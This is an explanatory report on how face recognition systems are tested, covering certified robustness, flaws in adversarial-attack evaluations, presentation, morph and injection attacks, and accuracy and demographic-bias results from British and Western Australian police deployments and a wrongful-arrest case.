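**Certified robustness** replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the decision. The proof concerns local robustness, so it applies to one pair of images at a time.

One method limits how strongly the network can react to a change. Let f(x) be the vector that the network produces for image x before anyone scales it to a standard length. The network is 1-Lipschitz if

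|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |x − x′| for all images x and x′.

This condition means that the vector never moves further than the image does. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. Paik, Kim and colleagues proved in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (2024) that the condition is enough to certify a face recognition system. Earlier proofs covered classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes, whereas a face recognition system has to compare people who were not in its training data.

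The geometry shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose a system compares a new image a with an enrolled image b that nobody has altered. Let θ be the angle between their vectors and θ_T the largest angle that counts as a match. If the attacker changes a by a distance r, its vector moves by at most r, so it turns by at most the angle whose sine is r/|f(a)|. The decision cannot change while that angle is smaller than the gap between θ and θ_T. For gaps below 90 degrees, this gives a certified radius of

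R = |f(a)| × sin(|θ_T − θ|).

The radius is larger when the vector is longer or the pair is further from the threshold. No attacker can change the decision for this pair by altering a by less than R, even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the network. The guarantee does not show that the decision was right.

For example, if the vector has length 2, θ is 40 degrees and θ_T is 60 degrees, then R is 2 × sin 20°, or 0.68, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 37,632 values of a 112 × 112 colour image, alters each value by 0.0035, which is less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Glasses that cover 5 percent of the image and change each of the 1,882 values there by 0.3 would move the image a distance of 0.3 × √1,882, or about 13, which is 19 times the certified radius.

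The guarantee therefore does not cover these glasses, although they may still fail to fool the system. It also does not cover make-up over a large part of the face. Either can also make the detector misplace the eyes or mouth, which shifts the crop and changes nearly every pixel. The proof starts from the aligned square, so the certified radius does not apply to what someone wears in front of the camera.

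Paik and colleagues found that an ordinary training method gave only a very small certified radius. They developed another method that gave larger radii, and confirmed their results in experiments with a proof-of-concept system.

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee without restricting the network itself. The computer adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the resulting vectors. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) extends this method from class labels to vectors. If the original vectors have length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged vector g satisfies

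|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ √(2/(πσ²)) × |x − x′|.

With σ = 0.25, the factor is about 3.2, so a change of 0.1 in the image moves the averaged vector by at most 0.32. More noise reduces the factor but also hides more of the face.

*LipNeXt* (2026) describes two drawbacks. The computer can only estimate the average from a sample of noisy copies, so it may certify an image that an attacker can exploit, typically in less than 0.1 percent of cases. Each image also needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs through the network, which would be too slow for many gates.

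The certified radii are small compared with the changes attackers can make. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified 49 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of object photographs, against changes smaller than 0.5. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested attacks on face recognition networks designed to resist perturbations. One attack that used the similarity scores succeeded, but its average change was as large as 9, far above the usual limits.

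Large changes can also leave a face recognisable to people. *Adversarial Image Translation* (2019) altered whole faces, and in 76.6 percent of answers, online workers judged that the original and altered images showed the same person. The paper compared its changes with the certified radius of a smoothed face recognition network, but did not claim to have broken the certificate, which covers only small changes.

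A certificate can use a different measure of distance. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) used an image generator to vary pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses, and certified networks' robustness to changes within set limits. The researchers set those limits by looking at generated faces and judging how far each attribute could change before the face became someone else's. The guarantee doesn't cover glasses that an attacker can make but the generator can't draw.

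### Two faults in a common attack test

Researchers also develop perturbations to protect privacy. A person alters a photograph before posting it so that face recognition systems no longer match it to them. This is a dodging attack with a different motive, and researchers have reported success rates above 90 percent. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined the tests of thirteen such methods from 2021 to 2026 and found that most of the tests used unsuitable thresholds and gave the networks images that a working system would not use.

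#### The thresholds

Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four thresholds, one for each of four standard networks. The values first appeared in 2021, and later researchers copied them, in some cases to six decimal places. Parlayıcı and colleagues found no explanation of where the values came from.

The thresholds were supposed to give an FMR of 1 percent. To check this, the researchers compared 500 unaltered face photographs with one another. They ran the comparisons once with the faces detected, aligned and cropped, as in a working system, and once with each whole photograph shrunk to the network's input size, as in many of the published tests.

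| Network | Copied threshold | FMR, aligned faces | FMR, whole images | Threshold for 1% on whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 0.202 |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.311 |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.483 |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.402 |

The copied thresholds come close to the target on aligned faces but give an FMR of 2.3 to 5.4 percent on whole images. Whole photographs of different people share backgrounds and framing, which raises the scores between strangers. These photographs had no identity labels, so the researchers repeated the test on another collection with one photograph of each labelled person. The FMR on whole images was 1.5 to 8.9 percent.

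Testing with a threshold that is too low makes dodging attacks look weaker than they are and impersonation attacks look stronger. Suppose the correct threshold is 0.40, a tester uses 0.30, and an attack produces a score of 0.35. If the goal is dodging, the attack succeeds at the correct threshold because the score is below it, but the tester records a failure. If the goal is impersonation, the attack fails at the correct threshold, but the tester records a success.

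Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two published impersonation methods, AMT-GAN and DiffAM, which alter a face's make-up in a photograph. Correcting the thresholds reduced AMT-GAN's success rate from 30.2 to 14.1 percent and DiffAM's from 31.6 to 14.7 percent. DiffAM's developers had reported 75.79 percent, and Parlayıcı and colleagues could not fully explain why their own result was so much lower.

#### The pipeline

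Only one of the thirteen methods was tested on aligned faces. To see how much alignment matters, the researchers ran the same 1,000 altered photographs for each target network through both pipelines, with a correct threshold for each. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded at dodging. One, MI-FGSM, is a standard attack that spreads its changes evenly over the photograph. The other, which the researchers had developed earlier, puts more of the change where it is likely to matter.

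| Attack | Whole image | Realistic pipeline | Realistic pipeline, after adapting the attack to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Attack that concentrates its changes | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |

In the realistic pipeline, MI-FGSM lost 56 percent of its measured effect and the other attack lost 7 percent. Most of the loss came from resampling. Alignment makes the face 1.28 times larger in the network's input than shrinking the whole photograph does, so each input pixel covers a different part of the perturbation. In a separate analysis of 300 photographs, MI-FGSM lost 30.9 percentage points, of which resampling accounted for 26.6 and cropping for 4.7. Turning the face upright added 1.5 points to the loss. The perturbation also shifted the detector's estimate of the face's position, which reduced the loss by 1.8 points.

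A low attack success rate in a realistic pipeline is not evidence that a system is robust. Once the researchers adapted the two attacks to the alignment step, both worked better than they had on whole images, as the last column of the table shows. A test of resistance therefore has to include attackers who know how the system prepares its images.

The choice of pipeline also changed the ranking of attacks. TIP-IM, the only method whose developers had tested it on aligned faces, looked far weaker than its competitors in the common test on whole images, where it succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. In the realistic pipeline, it succeeded 42.9 percent of the time.

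The losses were larger on three newer networks, at 90 to 98 percent for MI-FGSM and 20 to 69 percent for the other attack. MI-FGSM succeeded 13.1 percent of the time on Face++, a commercial service. The whole-image test had predicted a success rate of 72.0 percent, and the realistic pipeline had predicted 13.0 percent.

#### A measure without a threshold

Success rates can hide the size of the problem because they cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent. With a weak perturbation, MI-FGSM succeeded only 3.2 percent of the time on whole images, so it could lose at most 3.2 points. With a very strong one, it succeeded 96.3 percent of the time, and many scores were so far below the threshold that a moderate rise did not matter. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also compared the scores directly:

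Δcos = s_whole − s_aligned.

Each s is the cosine similarity between the altered photograph and the original in that pipeline. A negative result means the altered photograph stays more like its owner in the realistic pipeline than in the whole-image test, so the whole-image test overstates the protection. Across the perturbation strengths tested, the loss in percentage points varied 8.2-fold, but Δcos varied only 1.34-fold. An owner still needs a threshold to know how often an attack succeeds, so Δcos can supplement the success rate but not replace it.

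The study's evidence against the copied thresholds is broader than its evidence that the whole-image test exaggerates attacks. When the researchers generated the attack using each network's own image preparation, MI-FGSM's loss was 36 percent rather than 56 percent. On MobileFace, Δcos had the opposite sign in five of six combinations of attack and photograph collection. For impersonation, the researchers found no clear loss from the realistic pipeline once the thresholds were correct.

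### Fake faces in front of the camera

In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a printed photograph, a screen, a mask or a disguised face. Grother calls impersonation "spoofing" and dodging "evasion". Faces are easier to copy than fingerprints or irises because photographs of them are widely available, for example on social media and company websites.

A low FMR gives no protection against a good photograph of the victim, because the photograph produces something close to a mated comparison. Without attack detection, it succeeds in roughly

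1 − FNMR

of attempts. Suppose an owner raises the threshold so that the FMR falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million and the FNMR rises from 1 to 2 percent. Strangers now match 100 times less often, but good photographs of the victim still succeed about 98 percent of the time instead of 99. Better recognition can even help the attacker, because it lets the system match the victim from worse photographs.

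Systems therefore need a separate presentation attack detector. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these detectors, uses two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector mistakes for genuine faces. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine faces that it mistakes for attacks. Testers should report the APCER separately for each type of attack, because a detector that detects every printed photograph may miss most masks.

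The detector and the face comparison together determine whether an attack succeeds:

attack success rate = APCER × share of undetected attacks that match.

If the detector misses 5 percent of masks and 80 percent of those match the victim, 4 percent of the attacks succeed. The detector also rejects some genuine users. With a BPCER of 3 percent and an FNMR of 1 percent, the system rejects about 4 percent of them if the errors are independent.

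The FIDO Alliance's limits of 7 percent for each type of fake and 4 percent overall apply to the share of attacks that succeed, so they cover both steps. By the rule of three, 43 independent attempts without a success are enough to support the 7 percent limit. But repeated attempts with one mask are not independent, so a tester needs several masks and several people to wear them.

These limits apply only to the fakes in the test. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers printed three-dimensional face coverings with a computed texture that could get past both recognition and anti-spoofing software. A detector's results against paper and screen fakes do not show how it would perform against such coverings.

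### Morphed passport photographs

If a passport office accepts a morph (a portrait that blends two people's faces), both people may be able to travel on the same passport. The risk is greatest in countries that let applicants supply their own photographs, but every country that accepts those passports is exposed. As Apila's test showed, a threshold with a low FMR for strangers can still let most morphs match both people.

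Grother describes two opportunities to detect a morph. At the passport office, software can examine the submitted photograph for traces of blending. This can work well on morphs made with the blending programs in the software's training data, but not on those made with new programs. At the border, software can compare the passport photograph with a live image of the traveller. This works better on unfamiliar morphs because the software can use differences in identity as well as traces of blending.

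Some passport offices receive printed photographs and scan them. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) tested how this affects morph detectors that examine a single photograph. They printed 204 genuine portraits and 5,483 morphs from six blending methods, scanned them at two resolutions, and ran eight detectors trained only on digital images on the scans.

The researchers reported the equal error rate, here the rate at which APCER and BPCER are equal. The table shows averages over the six blending methods.

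| Detector | Digital images | Printed and scanned, 600 dots per inch | Printed and scanned, 300 dots per inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++ | 1.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| Inception-MAD | 9.7% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| FD-MAD | 5.1% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Average of all eight | 11.0% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

Every detector did worse on images that had been printed and scanned. FD-MAD had the second-lowest error rate on digital images but did worse than guessing on scanned ones, because it generally rated morphs as more genuine than real portraits. It relies on fine patterns in the image, which printing and scanning alter. A higher scanning resolution made little difference on average, and a second scanner gave similar results.

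A detector with an equal error rate of 41.9 percent would be almost useless at a passport office. If 10,000 people applied with genuine photos and 10 with morphs, it would flag about 4,190 of the genuine photos and miss about four of the morphs.

Printing and scanning did not make the morphs less effective. Paulo and colleagues measured this with the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of comparisons between morphs and the people in them that a face recognition system accepts. They used four systems, with thresholds set for an FMR of 0.1 percent on *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. Depending on the system and blending method, the MMPMR was 71 to 99 percent for digital morphs and 81 to nearly 100 percent after printing and scanning at 600 dots per inch. This may be because the process removes fine traces of blending but preserves the overall shape of the face. A system with a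 stricter threshold would accept fewer morphs, but they did not measure how many.

The study used a single printer, and training on printed images might restore some of the detectors' accuracy. Its 204 genuine portraits are also too few to measure a very low BPCER. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on them, the rule of three would only show a rate below 1.5 percent. A passport office should test its detector on photographs that have gone through its own printers and scanners, at a threshold chosen beforehand. It should report both APCER and BPCER, because printing can affect either. Paulo and colleagues note that an earlier NIST evaluation found mainly false alarms on printed genuine photographs, while FD-MAD missed more morphs.

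### Video injected behind the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with a digital image or video instead of showing a fake face to the lens. Grother separates the question of whether a presentation is legitimate from whether the image comes from a trusted camera. A presentation attack detector addresses the first question, but it may depend on signs such as the edge of a screen or the texture of paper, which an injected video does not contain. A low APCER therefore does not show that a system resists injection.

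The FMR is uninformative about injected video, as it is about printed photographs, because the video may show the victim's real face. Injection is a particular concern when people verify their identity remotely, since the attacker controls the phone or computer. At a border gate, the gate's owner controls the camera and its connection to the software.

Injection has a separate test specification, CEN/TS 18099, which the European standards body CEN published in 2024. A buyer should ask what share of injection attempts succeed with each method, and what share of genuine sessions the defence rejects. As with presentation attacks, the test should cover the whole system, including the app and the connection to the server.

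Repeated attempts with one injection tool, like those with one mask, are not independent. Software that blocks a tool once will usually block it every time, so 300 failed attempts may provide little more evidence than one, and a different tool might succeed on every attempt. The specification should require tests with many different tools, and further tests when attackers develop new ones.

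## Tests of police systems

The Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's results that their algorithm was highly accurate. They commissioned another test to find out how it performed in operation, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023).

A live system can miss someone on the watchlist whom the algorithm would recognise in a good photograph. A taller person may block the camera's view, for example, or the software may skip video frames to keep up with a large crowd. NIST's tests on stored photographs do not measure these misses.

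### Volunteers in the crowd

An ordinary deployment can't show how many wanted people a system misses, because nobody knows who all the passers-by are. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, solved this in its test of NEC's NeoFace V4 software by placing people whose identities it knew in the crowd (Mansfield 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*).

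In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers took part in four police deployments in London and one in Cardiff, among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. Most of the volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and the under-18s were police cadets. Staff took a custody-style photograph of each volunteer. The volunteers then walked past the cameras, usually ten times, and staff scanned a barcode on their badges after each pass. This produced about 4,000 passes by people whose identity, sex, age and ethnicity the testers knew.

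The police watchlists did not include the volunteers. The laboratory saved the video and later ran it through the software using the laboratory's own watchlists. To measure the hit rate (1 − FNIR), it enrolled the volunteers and calculated the share of their passes that triggered a correct alert. To measure the FPIR, it removed the volunteers from the watchlist, so any alert for one of them was false.

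Both watchlists also contained about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, split equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. The Metropolitan Police had never used a live watchlist of more than 10,000 images, but the laboratory used a much larger one to produce enough false alerts to study. Twelve of the 4,000 passes triggered a false alert at a threshold of 0.60. With a watchlist of 1,000 images, the expected number of false alerts would have been about 0.07, so the test would probably have found none.

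The laboratory then scaled the FPIR to the size of a real watchlist, since a low FPIR is roughly proportional to the number of images. For a watchlist of 10,000 images, the FPIR is 0.30% × 10,000 / 178,000 = 0.017%, or about one false alert per 6,000 passes. The hit rate needs almost no adjustment, because watchlist size affects it only when someone else on the list scores higher than the right person.

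The laboratory ignored alerts for members of the public because it could not tell which were false. Some of those people may have been in the custody photographs.

The test was easier than a real deployment. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were at most a few days old, while a wanted person's may be many years old. All five days were sunny, and the testers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. People who know the police want them may also hide their faces. The hit rate for real suspects is probably lower than in the test.

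### NEC and Corsight compared

In March 2026, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* applied the same method to software from another supplier. The table compares the two products at thresholds that police might use. Threshold values are not comparable between the products.

| | NEC NeoFace V4 | Corsight Apollo 4 |
|---|---|---|
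| Threshold | 0.60 | 55 |
| Hit rate | 89% | 89% |
| False alerts in about 4,000 passes | 12, from 7 people | 7, from 3 people |
| FPIR with the full image set | 0.30% | 0.17% |
| Expected FPIR with 10,000 images | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lowest threshold reported with no false alerts | 0.64 | 61 |
| Thresholds with significant group differences in false alerts | 0.58 and below | 50 and below |

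The laboratory's headline false alert rate is 1 in 5,700 for Corsight, with a watchlist of 18,000 images, and 1 in 6,000 for NEC, with a watchlist of 10,000. With 10,000 images, Corsight's rate would be about 1 in 10,000. Corsight's software therefore had fewer false alerts at the same hit rate, but those alerts came from so few people that the difference could be due to chance.

The Corsight test reused the street video from 2022, so it shows how the software handles that video, but not how a Corsight system would perform elsewhere with its own cameras.

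#### When group differences became significant

At a threshold of 0.60, seven volunteers triggered false alerts with NEC's software, too few to show a significant difference between groups. At 0.56, the number rose to 33, of whom 22 were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29 percent of the passes. With Corsight's software at a threshold of 50, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 2.67 percent for Black women, 0.52 percent overall and zero for white volunteers.

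Raising the threshold leaves fewer errors to compare, so a real difference between groups can stop being statistically significant. At Corsight's threshold of 55, the published averages imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven false alerts, on half of her ten walks. One Asian man and one Black man caused the other two. A test with errors from only three people could easily miss a large difference.

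A watchlist with a tenth as many images should produce about a tenth as many false alerts on average, but the alerts for one person, such as this woman, may not scale that way. If a single photograph caused all her alerts, she would still trigger one on about half of her walks past any system whose watchlist included that photograph, whatever the list's size, and none on her walks past other systems.

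The laboratory calls a system equitable if any significant difference between groups has negligible consequences in practice. For Corsight, it compared the highest FPIR of any group with national police guidance, which suggests keeping the rate below 0.1 percent. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000 images, the FPIR for Black women would be about 0.27 percent, so the laboratory judged the system not equitable. With 1,800 images at the same threshold, the rate would be 0.027 percent, and the laboratory judged the system equitable. The verdict combines an absolute limit with a comparison between groups, so it applies only to a particular watchlist size.

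#### Crowds, height and camera settings

With NEC's software, the hit rate was 91 percent when at most 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 85 percent when there were more. On the busiest day, it was 77 percent for volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91 percent for taller ones. Mansfield suggests that other people were blocking the camera's view of the shorter volunteers. The police cadets all came on that day, so the lower hit rate for people under 21 may be partly due to height and crowding. With Corsight's software, the hit rate ranged from 84 to 93 percent across the five days.

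The face detection settings also affected the results. With NEC's default settings at the London deployments, the overall hit rate was 85 percent, with ten false alerts. Less strict settings raised it to 89 percent, with 12 false alerts. In Cardiff, the cameras failed in 33 °C heat, and staff replaced them with a single camera without making the usual adjustments. Faces in its video were smaller and turned further away, and the hit rate fell. The laboratory restored the hit rate by changing the settings and running the saved video again. In live use, that would have been too late for people who had already walked past. A specification should therefore fix the face detection settings as well as the threshold, and limit how crowded the area can be.

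### The Police National Database

British police also use face recognition after a crime, to identify people in pictures from security cameras, phones or doorbells. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database (PND), and they make around 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator compares the results by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer. Under official guidance, a match is intelligence that needs further evidence.

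*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the National Physical Laboratory's test of the PND's software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The laboratory used photographs of the volunteers from 2022 to search about 180,000 images. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The table shows the results with a threshold.

| Threshold | Enrolled people found | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black |
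|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was about 100 times higher for Asian subjects than for white subjects, and higher still for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 9.9 percent for women and 0.4 percent for men.

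At the stricter threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, so the measured gap in false positives between groups disappeared, but the gap in misses widened. The software found 98 percent of enrolled Asian people, 91 percent of enrolled white people and 87 percent of enrolled Black people.

A false positive in these searches mainly affects the person whose custody photograph the software returns, because the police may treat them as a suspect. The laboratory estimated who would be affected if the people in the probes had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people the police arrest. In the figures it used, about 1 percent of people arrested were Black women and 69 percent were white men. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9 percent of the wrong top candidates, and white men 29 percent.

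Error rates in real searches are probably higher, because the PND holds about 100 times as many images as the test gallery and many of the pictures police submit are much worse than the volunteers' sharp photographs. By the rule of three, even the result at 0.90 is consistent with an FPIR of about 8 percent on the full database, and that assumes the test's 3,914 searches for people outside the gallery were independent.

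#### How the threshold went up and came down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, describes the police response, based on police documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

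The higher threshold had reduced the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 percent, or from 14,000 to 3,500 of the 25,000 searches a month. These figures do not show how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the potential matches were wrong. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 percent of the correct matches, while the police lost three quarters of their potential matches. The higher threshold may have removed many false positives, or correct matches that scored poorly because the images were bad. To find out, the police would have had to check a sample of the lost potential matches and record how many were correct.

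The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. The Home Office did say that at the setting the police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches if that person is enrolled. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate reached 99 percent only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, so the police were probably using a threshold at which false positives differed greatly between groups.

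#### What each side said

In the documents, police acknowledged that the higher threshold greatly reduced the impact of bias, but said it significantly reduced operational effectiveness. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

The Home Office said the software was more likely to incorrectly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It argued that checks by an operator and an investigating officer reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. It also said the police had reissued their training and guidance, and that it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The laboratory didn't test the human checks, so its results don't measure how many false positives those checks catch.

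The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He added that incorrect matches waste police time. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches, but nobody knew how many people they had questioned by mistake. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the officials who oversee police forces,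 said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

Cognitec replied that the police were using an old version. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the company said that later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The current version was 5.9.

#### Different ideas of "working"

The two sides used different measures of success. The forces judged the system by how many searches produced a lead, right or wrong. By that measure, lowering the threshold can only help, and the best system would return a candidate for every search. The Home Office cited the hit rate, which also never falls when the threshold drops, and relied on staff to catch the false positives.

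The critics focused on how often the system flags innocent people and whether some groups face a greater risk. If these were the only criteria, the best threshold would be one so high that the system never returned anyone. The ICO complained about disclosure, which error rates don't measure.

A specification with limits on both FNIR and FPIR for every group would have made the disagreement easier to resolve. The forces could have argued for a higher limit on false positives, but they would have had to state which groups would be affected. A compromise at 0.85 may also have been possible. At that setting, the software found 97.4 percent of enrolled people in the laboratory's test, and the FPIR was at most 0.6 percent for each of the three ethnic groups, but 1.2 percent for Black women. The police would still have had to test the setting with the full database and pictures like those they submit.

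#### The replacement software

The National Physical Laboratory (2025) also tested the Idemia algorithm that the Home Office bought for a new national face matching service. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias* reports that the laboratory found no differences in performance between groups. The Home Office claimed more narrowly that the police can use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance", so the choice of threshold still matters.

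The Home Office planned to start operational tests in early 2026. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm used for searches after a crime was still biased, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Earlier that month, the government announced an independent watchdog for police use of such technology, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

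### The Western Australia trial

Police in Western Australia ran a live trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. The WA Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives these results:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 9 |
| Arrests | 122 |
| Registered sex offenders identified and engaged | 146 |
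| People identified for welfare checks | 10 |

Western Australia Police reports an error rate of 0.00065 percent, or about one false alert per 153,000 faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate is 3.1 percent. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes how the police calculated the rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). Both rates follow correctly from the police figures.

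Nine false alerts is fewer than the laboratory's test of NEC's software would predict. AAP's *AI-assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* puts the watchlist at 8,000 people, but Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Unreliable Facial Recognition Technology Will Soon Be Used by Police Nationwide* puts it at 4,000 photographs. For 1.38 million passes at a threshold of 0.60, scaling the laboratory's result predicts about 186 false alerts with 8,000 images and about 93 with 4,000. At 0.62, it predicts about 31 and 16 respectively.

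The force may have used a stricter threshold. The WA Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) promises a threshold consistent with the laboratory's recommendations and British police experience, but does not give a number.

The way false alerts were counted could also explain part of the gap. The police commissioner said that each of the nine false alerts led to an interaction, although nobody was arrested. Officers are supposed to check every alert before they approach anyone. Either this check caught none of the false alerts, or the count leaves out the ones that officers dismissed on screen. The published totals also don't show what happened after at least five of the 283 alerts that the force did not count as incorrect, because the arrests, sex offenders and welfare checks add up to only 278.

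The WA Police Force relied on earlier tests for evidence of accuracy and fairness. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) names the algorithm as NEC's NeoFace M40 and says that NIST and the National Physical Laboratory have assessed it. In the laboratory's 2023 report, Mansfield identifies the tested software as NeoFace V4, so the names alone don't show that the versions are the same. That test also compared only Asian, Black and white volunteers in Britain, so it provides no error rate for Aboriginal Australians.

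The trial can't fill this gap because nine false alerts are too few to compare several groups, and the force has no count of how many people from each group walked past. The overall rate is also uncertain. If the false alerts were independent, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 in 340,000 to 1 in 80,000.

### Why live trials miss the misses

A false alert leaves a record, and an officer can usually find out whether it was wrong by checking the person's identity, but when the system misses a wanted person, there is no alert to check. The Western Australian system also pixelated the faces of people who did not trigger an alert and deleted their data immediately. This protected the privacy of more than a million people, but it meant that nobody could search the recordings later for wanted people the system had missed.

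The number of correct alerts doesn't determine the number of misses either. If all 283 remaining alerts in Western Australia were correct and the hit rate was 89 percent, listed people passed the cameras about 318 times and the system missed them about 35 times. If the hit rate was instead 60 percent, they passed about 472 times and the system missed them about 189 times, but the force would have published the same figures.

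In three deployments at the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, or about one per 15,000 faces. In the rest of the trial, it produced one per 4,200. The alert counts don't show whether fewer wanted people went to the show or the system missed more of them in the crowd, as NEC's software did on London's busiest day.

London's trial in Croydon also doesn't show what share of wanted people the system finds. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras and one triggered a false alert, according to Sky News' *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations, which shows that the system can find wanted people.

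A force can measure misses by adding volunteers to a live watchlist and recording each time they walk past. In the Corsight test, 401 volunteers were enough to estimate the hit rate at 89.3 percent, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. To make the result more realistic, the force should enrol photographs several years old and ask some volunteers to look at their phones or walk behind taller people.

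## Failures recorded in use

When face recognition software gives police a name, someone decides what to do about it. Volunteer tests end before that decision, and case reports are the main public evidence about it. Most come from lawsuits and journalism, so they often give only one side's account, but they include details that benchmarks leave out.

### One arrest, step by step

In August 2024, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, at his home in Fort Myers, Florida. He was charged with trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Dillon had never been there, and the charges were later dropped. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is suing on his behalf, and the account below follows the allegations in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

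The restaurant's security camera recorded the suspect in November 2023. An officer used his phone to photograph the screen playing the video, rather than copying the file. The face was low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The Jacksonville Beach police policy set no minimum image quality. A specification with a capture envelope would have excluded this image, or at least required the officer to get the original file.

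The ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* says that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office sergeant who ran the search used the statewide system operated by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. The system, FACES, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that it runs Idemia algorithms. Even at a false match rate of one in a million, a photograph of someone not in the gallery would falsely match about 38 images in a gallery of that size.

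The software put Dillon on a list of possible matches. The investigating officer's notes record that the sergeant reported "a 93% match on facial features". The ACLU alleges that the sergeant did not say how many other candidates there were or how they scored, so the officer could not tell whether Dillon stood out. The 93% score was also not a probability. A specification should require the operator to pass on the whole list, the threshold and the expected rate of false positives.

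The officer phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon told the officer he had the wrong man, and described a scar from his own hairline to his nose. The officer said he was convinced, and never checked the footage for the scar. A specification that treats the reviewer as part of the system would require a trained person to compare the faces, and a second person to repeat the comparison without knowing the first person's answer.

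The corroboration came from the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon out of six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. The officer left the licence plate evidence out of his warrant application, along with Dillon's denial and the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular customer. He also did not ask McDonald's for its mobile ordering records, although the suspect had apparently ordered online.

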